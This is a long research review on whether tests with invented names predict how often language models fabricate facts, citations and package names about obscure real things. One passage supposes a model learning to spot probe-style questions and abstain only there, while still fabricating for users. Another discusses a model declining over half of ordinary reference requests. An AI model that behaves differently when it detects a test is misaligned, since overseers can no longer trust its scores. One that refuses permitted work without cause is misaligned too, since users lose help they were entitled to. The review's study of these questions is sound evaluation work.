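A correlation of 0.755 is fairly strong, but it means that one set of abstention rates accounts for 57% of the variation in the other (0.755² ≈ 0.57). The remaining 43% could partly reflect differences between models in how they handle rare real names, which a buyer or developer would want to know about.

The correlation is also less certain than 64 data points would suggest, because they come from only eight models, with eight points each. If all 64 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.84. With only eight independent points, it would run from 0.11 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between.

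Because the points are pooled, some of the correlation may come from the questions, if a given wording makes all the models more cautious about both kinds of concept. Some may also come from Gemma 3 12B, which so rarely abstained on invented concepts that its eight points could have a large influence. Someone choosing between models needs the correlation across models for a single kind of question, preferably with and without Gemma 3.

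The drop in correlation from 0.755 to 0.322 for common concepts may also be partly a statistical effect. Many of the models seldom abstained on common concepts, so those rates had less room to vary, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Part of the drop could therefore occur even if the same general caution influenced all three sets of rates.

There is some sign of such general caution. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common ones, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that this may explain part of the models' good scores. If it does, a low false acceptance rate would still be associated with less fabrication about obscure things, but the model would be less selective about when it abstains.

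The invented names may also differ from rare ones in ways that models can use. On a five-point scale of specificity, human raters gave the invented entities an average of 2.64 and the rare entities 3.62. They also rated the invented entities less plausible (3.71 against 4.29), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only 60 entities, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

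The invented and real technical terms did not differ significantly on either scale. However, the two raters agreed on the terms' plausibility barely more than they would by chance, so this is weak evidence that the invented terms pass as real.

### Abstention and fabrication

The most important limitation is that Jung and Gonen measured whether models abstained on rare concepts, not whether their answers were true. A model that doesn't abstain on an invented concept has given a false answer, but one that doesn't abstain on a rare concept may be right. For example, a model that correctly answers yes to "Is this a real term?" for any rare concept has not abstained.

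The fabrication rate depends on both abstention and accuracy:

fabrication rate = (1 − abstention rate) × (1 − accuracy when the model answers)

Suppose two models each abstain on 40% of questions about obscure things. If the first gets half of its remaining answers right and the second gets a tenth right, the first fabricates on 30% of all questions and the second on 54%. No correlation between abstention rates could reveal this difference, because both models abstain equally often.

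Abstention is a much better guide when two models have about the same knowledge. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, so nearly all the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers.

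*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about real entities, includes a similar pair. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama fabricated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

Jung and Gonen's table also includes both models. Averaged over the four kinds of question, Llama falsely accepted invented concepts 7.3% of the time and Gemma 16.5%. Gemma's rate was about twice Llama's on both invented concepts and real entities, but each model's rate on the real entities was roughly four times its rate on the invented concepts. The benchmarks differ in their questions and scoring, so the factor of four is only a rough guide. Still, for these two models, the test with invented concepts gave the right order but greatly understated the rates on real entities.

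A third model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fits the pattern less well. It declined to answer 55.9% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. In Jung and Gonen's tests, with its reasoning effort set to low, it accepted between 55% and 80% of invented concepts when the question presupposed that they existed. That result suggests it would abstain less than Llama on real entities, but it abstained considerably more. The two tests may have used different reasoning settings, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

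### How both papers can be right

A correlation shows whether two quantities move together and ignores the distance between them. Five hypothetical models make the point:

| Model | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on obscure real names | Gap | Accuracy at which fabrication rates would be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 42% | 38 points | 66% |
| 3 | 70% | 33% | 37 points | 55% |
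| 4 | 60% | 25% | 35 points | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 14% | 36 points | 42% |

The correlation between abstention rates on invented and obscure real names is 0.998, so a researcher could reasonably call invented names an excellent proxy for obscure ones. But the models abstain an average of 37 points less often on obscure names, so it would also be reasonable to conclude that they struggle with obscure names and not with invented ones.

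Jung and Gonen report the correlation but not the average abstention rate on rare concepts, while Fan and colleagues report a gap but no correlation. The two papers don't contradict each other.

The last column shows how accurate each model's answers about obscure names would have to be for it to fabricate no more often than it does about invented names. Model 1 fabricates answers about roughly 10% of invented names. It answers half the questions about obscure names, so 80% of those answers would have to be right to keep its fabrication rate at 10%. The two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA example got 46% and 24% of their attempted answers right. At those accuracies, model 1 would fabricate on 27% to 38% of questions about obscure names. The models that score best on invented names have the most room to do worse on obscure ones.

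If the gap were always as steady as in this example, it would hardly matter, because developers could correct for it. They could measure a few models on both kinds of name, find the average gap, which is 37 points here, and subtract it from the abstention rate on any later probe. For these five models, the corrected rate would be wrong by no more than three points.

Real gaps are probably less regular. Thinking affected GPT-5.2's answers about niche items more than its answers about invented ones, so the gap depended on a setting that developers choose. A correction calculated with thinking off would be wrong with thinking on.

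The two papers may also have tested different degrees of obscurity. The title of a paper with 40 citations appears in about 40 reference lists, and probably in some catalogues and on its authors' web pages. If a model's training data included most of those, it contained the title many more times than the 15 matches that Jung and Gonen allow. Their rare concepts may therefore be almost as unfamiliar to a model as invented ones, while some of Fan and colleagues' niche papers are mentioned easily often enough to give a model something to guess from.

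Jung and Gonen's method could settle whether the middle zone exists, since it gives a corpus count for every real concept. Researchers could measure fabrication separately for concepts with up to 15 matches, 16 to 100, and so on up to common concepts. If the middle zone exists, the fabrication rate should rise as names become slightly more familiar, then fall once the model has learned enough to answer correctly.

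Web search could widen the gap between the two cases. Jung and Gonen noticed that assistants with search often abstain on invented concepts, and they attribute this to the search finding nothing. A search for a rare real concept may find a little, and the model can still get it wrong. A company that tested a search-equipped assistant on invented concepts could see a very low false acceptance rate that had little to do with the model's own caution.

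### Other comparisons

One result appears to conflict with that of Fan and colleagues. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a preregistered analysis of 42,845 model outputs. Its question groups include one about things that are obscure but real and one of questions with no answer. Fabrication was much more common on the unanswerable questions. If the reported coefficients are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the odds of fabrication were about seven times those in the baseline group for unanswerable questions, and only 1.4 times for obscure but real ones. The difference between the obscure but real group and the baseline was not statistically significant in the corrected analysis.

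This is less of a conflict than it seems, because some attempts at the obscure but real questions will be correct, while no attempt at an unanswerable one can be. Unanswerable questions also don't have to contain invented names, and a request for citations makes the model supply names itself. The study somewhat supports the view that models can avoid guessing about obscure things. Telling them that they could abstain reduced fabrication in every group, and most in the obscure but real one.

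*CoLoTa* (2025) compares obscure names with famous ones. It takes commonsense questions about popular people and places and replaces the names with less well-known ones from Wikidata, keeping the required reasoning the same. The models tested were state-of-the-art at the time, but they hallucinated notably more often on the obscure names instead of simply abstaining. One of the substitutes is Virginia Raggi, a former mayor of Rome, so "less well-known" covers people with a considerable public record. The comparison included no invented names, so it supports the idea that partial familiarity is risky but cannot show whether no familiarity at all would be safer.

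### A biography that its subject can check

Most users who ask about an obscure person cannot easily verify the answer. Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* by asking models about himself. He is a software researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, and says he is not widely known. He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in the reply.

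His results table lists 33 models, of which 13 made no errors, including several from the GPT-5 and Claude families and some older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. Grok 4 made nine errors and GPT-OSS-20B made at least ten. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors and the later Gemini 3 Pro preview made four.

Many of the errors were close to the truth. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and placed it at other French universities instead of Rennes. They credited him with software tools from his field that other people had written, including one by his former students. The models seem to have learned roughly who he is and filled in the details from what is typical of similar people. Other errors, such as giving him an interest in photography, had no such basis.

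A model asked about an invented name cannot produce a near miss, because there are no true facts to come close to. A reader would also find near misses, such as a doctorate dated one year off or a plausible tool credited to the wrong researcher, harder to notice than an entirely made-up career. Tests with invented names don't measure how often a model makes this kind of error.

The results are weak evidence for ranking the models because they come from a single answer per model to one question about one person. The answers also varied in length, and a longer answer has more opportunities for error. GPT-OSS-20B made the most errors, but its answer was the longest, at about eight times the length of GPT-5 nano's, which was the shortest and had no errors. Abstention also has no separate score. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure with that name, which Monperrus accepts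 as true but counts as a different kind of failure.

He also differs somewhat from the average individual he takes himself to represent, because he has published research and software under a name that, as far as he knows, nobody else has. Most people have a much thinner public record, and many share their name with someone better documented, so a model can also confuse the two.

Repeating the request with an invented researcher's name would have made this a paired comparison with little extra work. Neither of the two main papers includes such a comparison for people's names. Fan and colleagues used artworks and papers for their paired questions, and Jung and Gonen left out people's names to avoid privacy problems.

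## Whether training to abstain on unfamiliar names carries over

Jung and Gonen's correlation is across finished models, so it doesn't show whether training a model to decline invented names would also make it fabricate less about obscure real things. The obvious experiment is to train on invented names and test on real ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but they train models on questions about real people, on ordinary conversations or on maths problems, and then measure how far abstaining carries over.

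### Two kinds of wrong answer

How far training to abstain carries over may depend on why the model was wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sort wrong answers into two kinds. One is the unassociated hallucination, a wrong answer produced with little reliance on anything the model learned about the subject. For example, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" probably knows nothing about her and has picked a likely city.

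If the model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error has a different source. His name and the city often occur together in the training data, and the model follows that link even though he was born in Honolulu. This is an associated hallucination, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy. (Cheang and colleagues give "studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct use of the same link, but Obama's degrees are from universities in New York and Massachusetts. The association is apparently strong enough to mislead people too.)

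To separate the two kinds, the researchers gave two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 sentences to complete about the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people. They then blocked the model's attention to the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the answer begins. If the model's probabilities for the next word changed a lot, the answer had relied on that information. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

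That cut-off is fairly strict. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers fall below it, and a wrong answer that relied moderately on the person goes into the unassociated group. The group therefore probably includes some people the model knew a little about.

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%.

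The researchers suggest that associated hallucinations could account for a substantial part of errors in real use if people mostly ask about popular subjects. Their figures give this some support, since 14 of every 48 errors in the most popular group were associated, but unassociated errors were still more than twice as common in that group.

### Why one kind is easier to detect

Cheang and colleagues trained small classifiers on Llama's internal activity to tell wrong answers from correct ones. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 for associated ones, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its own answer worked well for detecting unassociated hallucinations (0.86) but no better than chance for associated ones (0.49). Checking whether five sampled answers agreed had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.62, respectively.

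The researchers explain this by how the model recalls facts. When the model knows little about a person, little information flows from the name to the answer, so its activity mostly reflects the wording of the sentence and looks much the same for different unknown people. When it knows more, its activity also reflects details of the particular person, whether or not the answer is right. They conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The known-entity signal has the same limitation.

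Some of the difference in detection comes from the labelling. An associated hallucination is defined as an error in which blocking the name has at least as much effect as it does for a typical correct answer, so these errors will resemble correct answers on any measure related to attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. In another test, which was not used for the labelling, they corrupted the model's activity at the name and at the end of the sentence, and associated hallucinations again behaved like correct answers.

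### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model represents unknown people similarly, a few examples should be enough to teach it to refuse questions about them. Cheang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. They took 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and replaced the wrong answers with refusals. They added 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly and kept those answers. After training the model on this mix, they tested it on 200 questions of each kind.

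The model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Where the model did recall something about the person, the training made it refuse more often but no better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its correct ones.

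Training a second version of the model on 1,000 associated hallucinations instead, which are errors about familiar subjects, did not solve the problem either. That version refused only 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

Combining the first model's refusal rates with the popularity figures gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. The calculation below assumes that each refusal rate is the same for popular and unpopular people, and that the model's other answers do not change.

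| Llama's answers | Least popular: before | Least popular: after | Most popular: before | Most popular: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 3.5% | 52% | 36.7% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 16.9% | 34% | 6.1% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 0.7% | 14% | 10.1% |
| Refusal | 0% | 78.8% | 0% | 47.1% |

Wrong answers about the least popular people drop from 95% to about 18%, and the model loses very few correct answers. For the most popular people, wrong answers drop from 48% to 16%, but the model loses almost a third of its correct answers. Associated hallucinations rise from 29% to 62% of the errors about popular people, so most of the remaining errors about them are of a kind that is hard to detect.

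All of the people in this experiment were real. The results are good evidence that learning to refuse questions about some little-known people carries over to other little-known people. They also suggest that this training does not usefully reduce mistakes about familiar people.

Applying this result to invented names requires a further inference, because the experiment used the names of real people. Ferrando and colleagues found that the same internal directions respond to invented and little-known names, so some of the benefit of training on invented names would probably carry over to real people the model knows nothing about. But the model could also learn something narrower, such as refusing when a name looks odd, which the real names in this experiment could not have taught it.

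### Training only on what the model knows

Fine-tuning can also affect fabrication even when it isn't meant to teach refusal. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it on good answers written by people or other models. Some of those answers contain facts the base model never learned. Training on them rewards the model for stating facts it cannot recall, which may teach it to guess.

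In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of removing facts the base model doesn't know from the training answers. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims and has another model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. If too little of the training answer remains, a refusal replaces it.

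For example, one training question asks which song some lyrics come from. The original answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the method replaces the original answer with a statement that the model has insufficient information. The method can therefore train a model to refuse when it would make a confident, consistent mistake, as well as when it knows nothing about the answer.

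Becker and colleagues applied the methods to about 3,500 ordinary conversations and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on each version. They had each model describe 500 real entities, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, and write biographies of 500 people who have one. A checking system split the answers into claims and compared them with evidence from the web or Wikipedia. The researchers also used a part of UnknownBench that mixes invented concepts with real ones, to test whether the models declined to describe the invented concepts while still answering about the real ones.

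The table shows the results. The last column follows from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

| Training data | Unsupported claims, varied entities | Unsupported claims, biographies | Invented concepts not refused | Real concepts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 23.4% | 64.0% | 56.1% | 11.7% |
| FLAME: the base model's own answers | 27.0% | 66.0% | 56.1% | 12.6% |
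| UNIT-cut: low-confidence claims removed | 18.8% | 54.9% | 62.3% | 14.3% |
| Evidence Rewrite: own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 19.9% | 57.7% | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite, without a step that lengthens answers | 20.8% | 62.2% | 49.1% | 17.0% |
| Recall Rewrite | 15.8% | 43.8% | 33.7% | 26.6% |

Recall Rewrite did best on all three measures of fabrication, as one would expect if the probe reflects a general tendency to abstain when there is nothing to recall. UNIT-cut and the full version of Evidence Rewrite do not fit this pattern. Both reduced unsupported claims about real things but made the model more likely to accept invented concepts, so a developer who used only the probe would have rejected them.

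Across the six models, the correlation between accepting invented concepts and making unsupported claims in biographies is 0.63. Excluding Recall Rewrite changes it to −0.65. With so few models, neither correlation is reliable, but the change of sign shows that the apparent agreement between the two tests depends on that one method.

The likely reason is that a model can fabricate less without refusing more. The UNIT-cut model refused only 3 of the 500 biography requests, so its improvement came from the content of its answers. The Recall Rewrite model refused 252. A probe measures refusals but not whether a model leaves a doubtful detail out of an otherwise good answer. For a partly known painter, that shorter answer may be what the user wants.

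The extra refusals were at least partly selective. Compared with training on the original answers, Recall Rewrite cut the number of supported claims in the biographies by about half (from 5,061 to 2,561) and unsupported claims by almost four-fifths (from roughly 9,000 to 2,000). Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people and things the ordinary model fabricated about, although the model also refused some well-known entities. But it refused more than twice as many of the real concepts in the probe, so part of its better score on invented ones comes from refusing more often in general.

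### The direction of transfer

Another experiment by Becker and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers. The training sets differed in the share of factual claims in those other answers that were already part of the base model's knowledge, which was 100%, 50% or 0%.

The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of the biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were supported. The other two models refused 13 and 4, and about 39% of their claims were supported. The first model also had the best combined score for precision and recall on invented concepts, while the other two refused those concepts about as rarely as the models trained with simpler methods. The researchers did not control the length of the answers, which differed somewhat across the three training sets.

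All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so refusals alone were not enough. They seem to work only if the other training answers don't teach the model to state facts it hasn't learned. A developer who adds a few hundred refusals about invented names to a training set and changes nothing else may therefore still be training the model to guess about real names.

In the experiment, training on ordinary conversations about real subjects also made the model better at refusing questions about invented concepts. This supports the view that a probe detects a general tendency, but a developer who trains on the probe needs the improvement to carry over from invented concepts to real subjects.

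Abstention may well carry over differently from unfamiliar names to unknown facts about familiar names than in the other direction. If every name in training is either invented or well known, a model can fit the training data perfectly by checking only whether a name is familiar, without learning to abstain when it lacks the particular fact.

### Transfer between kinds of question

There is better evidence that abstention carries over from one set of real questions to another. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models to say "I don't know" to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, and then tested them on three other question sets. They scored abstention from 0 to 100, giving credit for declining questions the original model got wrong and for not declining those it got right.

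Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 5.6 on a set of science exam questions when it was instructed to abstain if uncertain, before any abstention training. It scored 58.2 after a standard form of abstention training on TriviaQA, and its SimpleQA score rose from 64.0 to 96.1. The SimpleQA result is less impressive because the model knew so few of the answers that it could score well by declining nearly every question. The same training raised Qwen3 8B's SimpleQA score by only five points.

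An and colleagues used a classifier to separate questions the model could answer from those it could not, and found a "gray zone" where the two overlap. When they trained Llama only on the quarter of questions furthest from the dividing line, it balanced answering and abstaining better than with the standard method on all three new sets.

This is mildly encouraging for training with invented names, which are presumably among the clearest examples of things a model does not know. But the selected questions were all about real subjects, and they also included clear examples of things the model did know. A training set with the same variety of real subjects among the questions a model can answer and those it can't would give it less opportunity to rely on odd-looking names.

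Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, including ALCUNA, which is built around artificial entities, and FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. This stage used only maths problems, about 30% of which had no solution.

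On SelfAware, a set of questions on topics such as unsolved problems and the future, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set, is more informative about obscure subjects because part of it covers Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that rarely appears in training data. Neither set was used in the training. The figures below for wrong answers are the remainder after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

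| Part of Abstain-QA | Unanswerable questions refused: before | After | Answerable questions answered wrongly: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7% | 45.5% | 44.5% | 40.7% |
| PopQA (well-known and obscure entities) | 35.8% | 60.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 15.0% | 14.6% | 38.7% | 39.7% |

On PopQA, the model refused many more of the unanswerable questions, but wrong answers to the answerable ones fell by only about three percentage points. Wrong answers about Carnatic music fell by about four points. Accuracy hardly changed on either set of questions, so the model was replacing only a few wrong answers with abstentions.

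The scoring may explain why the effect was so small. In the reinforcement learning stage, a wrong answer to a solvable problem scored 0 and "I don't know" scored −1, so the model scored better by guessing even when it had no idea what the answer was. Liang and colleagues included this penalty to prevent excessive refusals, and it did reduce needless ones. But it also encourages guessing even more strongly than the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticise, most of which score a wrong answer and an abstention equally.

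### When nobody tells the model that it may abstain

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another reinforcement learning study, used a gentler rule that gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 10%. The short questions came from TriviaQA and from sets of maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer.

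The trained models made far fewer errors on SimpleQA, which was not used in training. With the researchers' preferred version of the method, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The change was therefore almost entirely from guessing to abstaining. The same model also declined about 30% of requests for biographies instead of making unsupported claims. The training included real trivia questions as well as synthetic, unanswerable maths problems, so the synthetic problems alone may not explain why the model became more careful about people.

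Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would still abstain without being told to. In this experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user's message.

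The researchers do not say which model or test set produced this result. If the questions were unsolvable maths problems, the fall may have been smaller than it sounds, since the original Qwen3-4B correctly declined only 5.5% of those, compared with 53.9% on SelfAware. It is also unclear why the half of the training prompts without an instruction had no effect. The model may never have tried refusing on those prompts, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows.

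The experiment shows how a test with invented names could mislead a developer whose test prompts differ from those used in deployment. A model could decline to describe almost every invented name when the test prompt reminds it that it may say "I don't know", then describe the same names to users who give no such reminder. However, the experiment did not use invented names, and it does not show that all abstention training depends on an instruction. Lu and colleagues saw a similar dependence on instructions in models without abstention training.

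The good results for Abstain-R1 have the same limitation, because Liang and colleagues kept an instruction in their test prompt to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Their results show that abstention carried over to new subjects, but not that the model would still abstain without the instruction.

### Whether an invented name looks like a test

Users rarely tell a model that it may abstain, and they rarely ask about invented terms like "entermolecule chemistry". A model could learn to treat a strange name in a short, formulaic question as a sign of a test, and abstain. It would then have a low false acceptance rate on such tests even if it still made things up about obscure people and papers in ordinary conversations.

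This is a stronger form of the hypothesis that models respond to cues that only invented names carry. None of the training experiments described here tests it. It is an unlikely explanation for the improvement Becker and colleagues saw, because their models learned from ordinary conversations, which gave them no particular reason to associate strange names with tests. Training on thousands of probe questions would give a model much more opportunity to learn that association.

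Developers could check for this by putting the same invented names into realistic messages, such as a request for help with an email that mentions one in passing. If abstention dropped sharply, the model was probably relying on the form of the question. A similar drop for obscure real names would suggest that the longer message itself was the cause.

A small extension of the experiment by Cheang and colleagues could test whether the training transfers. One copy of a model would be trained to refuse 1,000 questions about invented people, and another to refuse 1,000 questions about real people that it had answered wrongly. Both would also train on the same 1,000 correct answers. Researchers would then test both copies on new invented people, on real people about whom the original model can answer nothing correctly, and on real people about whom it can answer a few questions correctly. If the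 copy trained on invented people refused as many questions about the second group as the other copy did, a developer could use invented names for training with some confidence. The third group would be the harder test, because both copies could do well on the first two just by refusing whenever a name is unfamiliar.

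## Tests in which the model must supply the names itself

In a fictitious-entity probe, the user supplies a false name and the model has to reject it. When someone asks for court cases, journal articles or software packages, the question may contain only familiar words, so any false name first appears in the model's answer. For example, a doctor's question about which trials support a common treatment contains no false name for the model to reject.

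The doctor's question therefore contains no unfamiliar name like the one that strengthened the refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model could still detect a problem after writing an unfamiliar title, but by then it has already started to answer.

When the model supplies the names, it can choose ones it knows well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a test in which GPT-4o supplied 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Narrow topics have fewer famous papers to choose from. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes another test, in which GPT-4o fabricated 28–29% of its references on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depressive disorder.

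### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

The main part of HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. After the model answers an opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

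Outside programming, the researchers instruct the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging system then picks out claims that have a citation, looks for each source online and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It judges separately whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of these three subjects and checked five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject.

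On the 120 or so claims that two people labelled by hand, the judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time about the source and 87.9% about the content. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% of the time about the source and 92.5% about the content. The judge is therefore more reliable on whether a source exists than on what it says.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages, functions and function arguments that do not exist. One such error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. The table shows the rates for some of the models, all released in the second half of 2025:

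| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 37.2% |
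| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% |

Web search cut the average rate for Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. Almost all of the improvement was in research and medicine, and the programming rate went up slightly.

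Admitting ignorance does not directly improve these rates, because the published instructions for extracting claims exclude hedges and expressions of uncertainty. A model that declined half the requests would therefore score better only if its remaining claims were more reliable, whereas declining always improves a probe score.

### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The last column below is the overall hallucination rate minus the first column, which gives the share of claims that correctly cite a real source that does not support them.

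| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content unsupported | Source correct but content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's rate of failed references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two measures overlap heavily because a nonexistent paper cannot support a claim.

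Only the failed references resemble what a probe tests, and they are the smaller part of the problem. Search removed most of them for GPT-5.2 but hardly changed how often the model cited a real paper for something the paper did not support. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they often could not check the details. The team also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between the two models.

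A reference can fail even when its source is real. Under the published instructions for legal claims, which the researchers say resemble those for research, one wrong detail is enough to fail a reference, so a real case cited with the wrong year counts the same as an invented one.

In the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation (20.5%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (3.9%). By the second turn, the false reference is in the text the model reads, as it would be in a probe, but the model wrote it. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which would help explain why hallucination rates rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because the questions narrowed from building something to fixing one part of it.

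### A missing reference in a biomedical paper

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only how well models name sources. The researchers took 69 passages from published papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. In 50 of the passages, the original reference was itself fabricated. Models without web search had to supply the missing reference, including its authors, journal, year and an identifier. The researchers looked for each title the models gave in four bibliographic indexes and checked near matches by hand.

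Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that was in none of the indexes, which the researchers count as fabricated. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and the model declined in the remaining 1.7%. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

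These figures depend on how well the indexes cover the literature, although the hand checks and the use of four indexes help. Automatic checks can leave many citations unresolved. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), the share was 36–61% in nearly all the conditions tested. A manual check of 35 unresolved citations found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 still could not be resolved.

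References to real papers could also contain errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same share of real papers with working identifiers (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those that named individual authors, and Sonnet for only 28.7%. Models typically got the first author right and invented the co-authors. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so some fully correct references may have been useless to a reader.

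Opus 4.8 achieved its low fabrication rate partly by declining 52.1% of the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in more than 84%. If the two models know roughly the same papers, Opus 4.8 would have named a real paper in most of the cases where it declined.

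Whether that is poor selectivity depends on what the refusals were meant to prevent. Opus 4.8's stated reason was that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and Sonnet 4.5's many wrong author lists suggest that this concern was reasonable. Refusing prevents those errors too, but it also withholds a title that a researcher could have looked up.

### Invented software packages

Programmers often install software packages that a model recommends. If the model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and upload malware under it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they gave, and open models invented 21.7%.

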